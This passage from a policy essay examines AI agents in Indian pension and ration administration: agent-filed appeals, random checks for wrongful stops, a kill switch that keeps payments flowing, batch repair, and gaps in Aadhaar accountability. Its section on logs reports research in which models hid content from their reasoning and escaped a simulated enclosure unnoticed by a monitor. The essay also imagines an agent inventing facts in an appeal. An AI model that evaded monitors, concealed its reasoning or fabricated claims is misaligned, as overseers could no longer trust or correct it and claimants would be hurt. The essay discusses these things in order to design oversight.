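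Some people will appeal only to keep receiving payments, so offices should hear appeals quickly. An office could also end interim payments to someone who misses two hearings, but only after an official has found out why. Demanding the money back from everyone who loses would deter people with good cases, so the office should demand it only from those who knowingly lied. Food needs stricter protection than cash because grain delivered in March can't replace the meals a family missed in January.

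People an office never admitted to the scheme have no payments to continue, so their main protection is a deadline for the office to act.

### Appeals that agents file

In 2016, Scroll.in pointed out that the Aadhaar Act had created no independent local body to hear complaints and no compensation for benefits lost through failed checks. A member of parliament asked about compensation in 2020, but the ministry's answer did not address this. People therefore have to appeal under each scheme's own law. The National Food Security Act, for example, provides for a grievance officer in every district and a state food commission above them. Few people who lose a ration know this, but an AI agent acting for the citizen could tell them.

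The agent could also request the records, notice that the father's name is missing, draft the appeal in the right form and send it the same evening. There is a good case for allowing this, since a wrongly filed appeal rarely leaves the claimant worse off and a missed deadline may end her claim. When time is short, the agent should be able to file a one-sentence appeal to meet the deadline and add the facts later.

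The agent needs supervision on the facts it states. If it invents a hospital stay to explain a missed deadline, the officer will hold the lie against Savitri, so someone should read the statement to her before it is filed. The agent should not withdraw the appeal, accept a smaller pension or admit anything on her behalf unless she has agreed to that particular step. She must also be free to attend and speak for herself, whatever the agent has filed.

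If such agents work, many more people will appeal. Suppose an office can hear 1,000 appeals a month and normally receives 800. If agents raise that to 3,000, the backlog will grow by 2,000 a month, and after six months a new appellant would wait a year. If payments continued while people waited, the finance department would soon want to end either those payments or the use of agents.

Charging a fee or banning agents would shorten the queue by excluding the people least able to appeal without help, and it would hide why the queue is long. When a statewide register wrongly stops tens of thousands of pensions, as happened in Haryana, tens of thousands of appeals reflect the actual size of the problem. An office should group appeals that share a cause, decide the common question once and reinstate everyone affected, including those who never appealed.

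The office can also spend less time allowing clear appeals than deciding the rest. Two minutes may be enough for an officer to see that two records list different fathers and lift a suspension, but it is too short to uphold one. Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 appeals are that clear. An officer working from a state-side agent's list could allow them in 60 hours. The other 1,200 would need a proper hearing of perhaps an hour each. The total would be 1,260 hours, which would take about ten officers, compared with 23 if every appeal took an hour. The agent should never reject an appeal, and the officer who hears one should not be the reviewer who approved the suspension.

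Some appeals will be bogus. A middleman with an AI agent could lodge 300 appeals that nobody asked for and charge a fee for each. A signed record of who authorised the appeal helps, and so does a short call to ask the claimant whether she wants it. The office should drop an appeal only if she says no, and should not treat an unanswered call as a withdrawal.

### The cost objection

These safeguards cost money that the state could spend on food. They also keep ineligible people on the list for longer, which keeps eligible families off it where the law caps the number of places. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that in a country that collects as little tax as India, cost-effectiveness is as much a moral duty as reducing exclusion.

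Even with the home visits, the review can pay for itself within a month. If each reviewer costs the department 60,000 rupees a month (an invented but plausible figure), the 256 reviewers cost about 15.4 million rupees, or 154 rupees a case. Suppose they find that only a third of the 100,000 proposed suspensions are right. Ending those pensions, at 1,000 rupees a month each, saves about 33 million rupees in the first month and the same in every later month that the payments would have continued.

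The department would take longer to recover the cost of the 20-minute reviews if the benefit were small or the agent's proposals were often wrong. If only 2% of the proposals were right, it would need nearly eight months. In that case, 98,000 of the 100,000 people would be entitled to their pensions, and the sensible way to save money would be to stop generating the list.

A manual fallback need not be expensive either. In the eight Andhra Pradesh districts that Muralidharan and colleagues studied, the smartcard system for the jobs scheme cost about $4 million a year and reduced theft by an estimated $38.5 million, even though the paper list was still in use for anyone who needed it. Theft is harder to prevent in Jharkhand's grain shops, because a dealer with a register can steal more easily than a village woman with a cash box, but a state that expects that much fraud can pay for more visits.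 The objection is strongest against hearings that drag on for months, but the state controls their cost because it decides how many officers to hire and how many suspensions to propose.

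## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and repairing errors

Reviewers see only the suspensions that an agent proposes, and appeal officers see only the people who appeal. Neither would notice a pensioner whose payments lapsed because the agent did not complete her renewal, or one who lost her pension and did not appeal. Once an agent is in use, the department has to search for such people. It also needs to be able to stop the agent without interrupting pension payments, and to correct errors for people who never complained.

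### What to count

Suppose a state renews 200,000 pensions a month with an agent's help. It stops 4,000 of them, and 1,000 of those people were in fact entitled. The wrongful-stop rate is 0.5% of renewals, but the department doesn't know that yet. It can start with four counts from its own records:

| Count | Out of | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse actions | All renewals due that month | A fall could mean better matching, or suspensions waiting in a queue |
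| Stops reversed on appeal | All appeals, and all stops | A high share of successful appeals points to bad decisions; very few appeals may mean that the notices never arrived |
| Use of the fallback | Everyone who tried to collect | A rise could mean broken scanners, or dealers who have finally learned the procedure |
| People who stop collecting | Everyone who collected in the previous three months | They may have died, moved or given up |

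A payment that ends because a deadline passed belongs in the first row, even if neither an official nor the agent decided to end it. The department should break down all four counts by district, by the groups it tested separately, and by model version.

Reversals are easy to misread. Suppose 25% of the 4,000 stops were wrong, and 200 of the people affected appeal and 130 win. The minister can report that appeals overturned only 3% of stops, and a critic can reply that 65% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure measures the share of stops that were wrong.

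### Why complaints undercount harm

Those 130 successful appeals account for about one in eight of the people whose payments were wrongly stopped. Some of the rest may not know yet. Surjan Singh, the pensioner in Faridabad, found out after about 18 months, when his savings had run out. Others can't afford the bus fare to the office, or don't want to annoy an official they will need again.

Even when people complain, their complaints can go missing. CAG, the national auditor, found in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) that UIDAI's regional offices took complaints by phone, post and email without entering them in the central system. Nobody passed unresolved complaints up to the next level, so people had to start again.

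The complaints that did reach the central system are hard to interpret. Complaints about authentication rose from 48,041 in 2017–18 to 446,269 in 2018–19, while the number of authentications fell by about 14%. The rise may mean that the checks became much worse or that complaining became much easier.

The department therefore needs to contact people at random, whether or not they have complained. Each month someone outside the pension office could draw 2,000 names from the renewals that fell due and ask each person whether the money arrived. That person should draw the names after the agent has finished with the cases, so that neither the agent nor the staff can take special care over the sampled ones.

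Phone calls alone would miss too many errors. Suppose callers reach 1,500 of the 2,000 people and find three whose benefits were wrongly stopped, a rate of 0.2%. There might be another seven among the 500 who didn't answer, because people with a dead phone or a grandson's number on file are also the ones an agent fails to reach. Somebody has to visit those 500, or about a dozen people per district in a state with 40 districts.

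### An alarm at 20 cases

At a wrongful-stop rate of 0.5%, 2,000 random checks a month will find about ten cases. The number will vary by chance, so the department needs to decide in advance how many cases should trigger an alarm. If it chooses 20, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 0.3% of months, or roughly once every 25 years.

If the supplier changes the model and the rate doubles to 1%, the checks will find an average of 20 cases a month, and the alarm will have about a 53% chance of sounding each month. The department will wait an average of 1.9 months for it, during which the state will wrongly stop about 3,800 pensions, 1,900 more than at the old rate. There is a one in ten chance that the alarm will not sound for three months, by which time 3,000 extra people will have lost their pensions. If the visits take a month to finish, that adds another 1,000.

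Lowering the alarm to 15 cases would catch the doubled rate in about 90% of months, but it would also cause roughly one false alarm a year. That is acceptable if the department responds only by pausing new stops for a week while someone reads the cases. The department could pause new stops at 15 cases and switch the agent off at 20.

The department can do better still by also checking people whose payments have ended. Of 400 such people chosen at random, about 100 would normally be entitled, compared with about 160 after the doubling, a difference too large to miss. The wider sample is still necessary because the register lists some people as paid who have received nothing, for instance when the money went to a wrongly linked account.

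A statewide total can also miss a cluster of wrongful stops in one district. A district with 5,000 renewals would get 50 of the 2,000 checks, which would normally find one wrongful stop every four months. If all 1,000 extra stops fell on that district, its 50 checks would find about ten, but the statewide alarm at 20 would have only an even chance of going off. An alarm set at three cases in any one district would almost certainly catch this. Across 40 districts, it would go off by chance about once a year.

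### Stopping the agent while payments continue

In engineering, a "safe state" is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. A lift, for example, stops and its brakes hold. The safe state for a benefit system is that the agent stops and payments continue.

Continuing payments while the agent is off needs planning, because many schemes would stop them. If the department switches off its agent for two weeks, about 100,000 renewals will fall due with nobody processing them. Under rules like those of Savitri's invented scheme, all of those pensions would lapse. The faulty agent, even at the doubled rate, would have wrongly stopped only 1,000 in that time. An official who knew this would be right to hesitate before switching it off, and the agent would keep running.

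In a proper safe state, the department withdraws the agent's permissions, cancels any suspensions that haven't yet taken effect, and extends every open deadline. The treasury pays everyone on the last list that officials trust. The department puts requests to change a bank account on hold, and the money goes to the old account. Staff answer calls meant for the agent. They also take new applications by hand, since new applicants have no existing payment to continue.

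A two-week pause would cost the state a modest amount. In the running example, 3,000 of the 4,000 monthly stops were correct, so the pause would let about 1,500 people keep a pension they should have lost. Paying each of them 1,000 rupees for an extra month would cost 1.5 million rupees, some of which the state could recover.

Before launch, someone with legal authority must sign an order allowing pensions to be paid on expired renewals while the agent is stopped, because a treasury officer may otherwise refuse to pay them. Any district pension officer should be able to stop the agent in her district without asking permission, but restarting it should require a written finding about what went wrong. The department should also rehearse stopping the agent and check afterwards that pensioners received their money.

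A regulator needs to take the same care when it cuts off an agency. The national auditors recommended that UIDAI consider suspending organisations that miss their annual security audit. That is a reasonable threat to a phone company. But if UIDAI suspended a state food department whose shops had no working fallback, people would be unable to collect their rice because an official had forgotten to arrange an audit.

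### Small batches and whole-batch repair

The department can limit the damage from an undetected fault by releasing stops in small batches. A batch here means all the stops based on the same rule, model version and copy of a register. Each stop should carry its batch number, whichever officer approved it.

Staged release could have prevented many wrongful stops in Haryana's Yamunanagar district, where officials later restored about 90% of the nearly 38,000 pensions they had stopped. If the state had first stopped 200 pensions and sent someone to see each pensioner, it would probably have found that about 180 were entitled to their pensions, and it could have left the remaining pensions in place. Staged release works less well for rare errors. If a fault affects one stop in a thousand, a first batch of 200 would usually contain no cases of it.

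If a sample shows that a batch of removals is faulty, the office should restore everyone in the batch first, then recheck each case while payments continue. Asking each person to appeal would mainly help those who know how. Restoring everyone will put some ineligible people back on the list for a month or two, until the office rechecks them.

Restoring a batch is hard because other systems may have copied the error. In Haryana, the family register again listed Ram Chander and Ompati as alive while another database still listed them as dead. The office therefore needs a list of every system that received the change, and should send each one a correction and follow up until the correction is confirmed. It should also reverse only the fields that the batch altered. If a pensioner has since opened a new bank account, restoring her entire old record would send her money to the old account.

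The office should pay missed benefits without requiring a new claim. It knows the monthly amount and the months it missed, so it can calculate the sum, pay it and send a letter explaining it. Requiring a form would exclude some of the same people again. Other schemes should ignore the lump sum in their income tests, or recipients could lose their ration cards.

Full back payment doesn't cover the interest on money people borrowed while their payments were stopped. A pensioner who borrowed 1,000 rupees at the start of each month for six months, at 3% a month, would owe 630 rupees in simple interest. The office caused that loss and could reasonably pay the interest. The National Food Security Act provides for a cash allowance when entitled people don't receive their grain, and an office that knows whom it wrongly excluded shouldn't wait for them to ask for the allowance.

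### What the logs can prove

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own report, divides oversight into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Investigators depend heavily on logs. Suppose Savitri's pension has stopped and the pension register keeps its own signed log. An investigator could establish that the agent opened death entry 4471 at 10:42 on 3 March, that it never opened the field with Savitri's father's name, and that an officer approved the stop 40 seconds after receiving it. That would be strong evidence that both the match and the approval were careless.

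The log couldn't prove that entry 4471 is about her, or that she heard the phone message recorded as "delivered". It might also be deleted too soon. According to CAG, the 2018 Aadhaar judgment barred keeping authentication data beyond six months and struck down a regulation that provided for archiving it for five years. This is good for privacy, but UIDAI's record will be gone by the time someone discovers a lost payment after 18 months. She would have to rely on the agency running the scheme, which must keep its own log for longer. If a payment stopped, the department should preserve the log for that case until the time for appeals has passed.

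A log of actions also cannot explain why the agent took them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not fully explain their actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading it is a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour and should be used alongside other methods. They also warned that this method might not keep working.

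AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are declining. Some are declining faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes. Comparing two pension records is presumably much easier than either, so an agent could settle Savitri's case without writing any reasoning that an investigator could read.

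Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. In another test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

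In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance. By November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. None of this suggests that a pension agent will deliberately work against pensioners. In a benefit office, the main worry is probably plain mistakes, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists among the things that monitoring should detect. The practical difficulty is that an agent's reasoning may be fluent but leave out whatever decided the case.

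An investigator can get better evidence by running the case again. If the department has kept the model version, the instructions and the records as they stood on the day of the decision, she can run the case 20 times, then change the father's name on the death entry and run it 20 more. If the agent recommends stopping the pension just as often, the father's name did not affect its recommendation, even if its written reasoning cites the name. Suppliers retire models, so the contract must require the supplier to keep old versions available.

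### When no agency owns an exclusion

All these measures need an office that is required to act on them. Outside scrutiny of Aadhaar since 2021 shows that such an office can easily be missing.

The national auditors examined UIDAI's work from 2014–15 to 2018–19. They cited a government estimate that 49% of authentications failed in Jharkhand in 2016–17, compared with 6% in Gujarat. UIDAI replied that it had not analysed the reasons because it receives no location data. It doesn't receive the purpose of a check either. UIDAI added that the success rate for fingerprints had risen from 70–72% in 2016–17 to 74–76% in 2019–20, but gave the auditors no basis for these figures. They are hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement to parliament that 94.5% of biometric checks had matched in 2017. The two rates may measure different things, but an official could not use either to set a baseline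 for an agent.

Residents paid for poor records. If someone's fingerprints scanned badly at enrolment, the operator could force the system to accept them after four failed attempts. UIDAI allowed this so that nobody would be left out, but people whose prints later failed had to pay for an update. In 2018–19, 22.3 million of the 30.4 million biometric updates were voluntary, the kind that carries a fee. The auditors asked UIDAI to reconsider the fee, since UIDAI could not say why the checks failed and the residents were not to blame.

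They also found that nobody had written the regulation, required by Section 8 of the Aadhaar Act, on other ways to identify people whose check fails. Of the 204 organisations requesting authentications in 2018–19, 106 had an outside auditor examine their systems, while UIDAI audited eight. Those audits covered security, so they would not have shown how many people went without food even if every organisation had complied.

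UIDAI accepted the auditors' recommendations in October 2020. It also reported that it had cut its complaint backlog from 58,697 to 27,654. By March 2021 the backlog had risen to 48,000.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the audit in July 2025. Its members told officials that several people were not getting benefits because their biometrics did not match, as Joy reported in *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach*. The officials mentioned face recognition and promised to look into the matter. Some members were more concerned about ineligible people using Aadhaar to claim benefits (PTI, 2025). The committee gave UIDAI six weeks to produce a plan for reducing failures, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*.

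Twenty days after the hearing, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament that the organisations providing each service carry out the authentication. Its reply mentioned no survey of lost benefits. The ministry is correct about who carries out the authentication, but this arrangement leaves UIDAI responsible only for the identity match and no one responsible for whether the person receives food.

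The committee had also pressed UIDAI to remove dead people from its database faster. By then UIDAI had received about 15.5 million death records from the Registrar General and, after checking them, deactivated 11.7 million Aadhaar numbers. If one in a thousand of those numbers belonged to someone still alive, 11,700 people lost a number their food or pension might depend on. If they complained, the registrar could say it only supplied the records, UIDAI could say it only validated them, and the pension office could say it only followed UIDAI.

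PRS reported that the committee that reviewed the ration system in July 2026 asked every state for a dated plan to deal with failed checks and other problems, and asked the central government for quarterly reviews. This was an improvement because it at least named who should act. But the committee also listed 22 million inactive ration cards among its "suspect" beneficiaries, and the published summary doesn't estimate how many belong to people whose fingerprint checks keep failing.

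Lack of money is part of the problem. UIDAI received 5.7 billion rupees for 2026–27, a quarter of the 22.7 billion it said it needed, according to ThePrint's *As UIDAI’s budget falls to a fourth of funds sought*. Aadhaar biometric checks have also spread to subsidised cooking gas, according to Burt's (2026) *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*. This adds another set of offices that could each blame the others.

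A simple rule would help. Whatever the cause, the office that runs the scheme should keep the person paid or fed, and then pursue whoever caused the failure. It is the only office that knows what she was due. The causes can be divided like this:

| What went wrong | Who corrects the cause | What that office should publish |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI's system rejects a genuine fingerprint | UIDAI | Failed checks for each organisation and type of scanner |
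| The shop has no connection or a broken scanner | State food department | Hours offline and exceptions used, by shop |
| A register lists a living person as dead | The registrar who made the entry | Living people found among its death records |
| UIDAI deactivates a living person's number | UIDAI | Numbers restored, and how long it took |
| Two registers disagree about a name | The office that wants to act on the difference | Mismatches settled without the claimant travelling |
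| The agent misreads a record | The pension department, which can claim against its supplier | Wrongful stops found by random checks |
| A household stops collecting and nobody knows why | State food department | Households visited, and the reasons they gave |

Some failures will have two causes, and offices will argue about them. A named district officer should settle those disputes, but the payment should be restored first. Ram Chander and Ompati could then have bought food while two offices debated which database had wrongly recorded them as dead.
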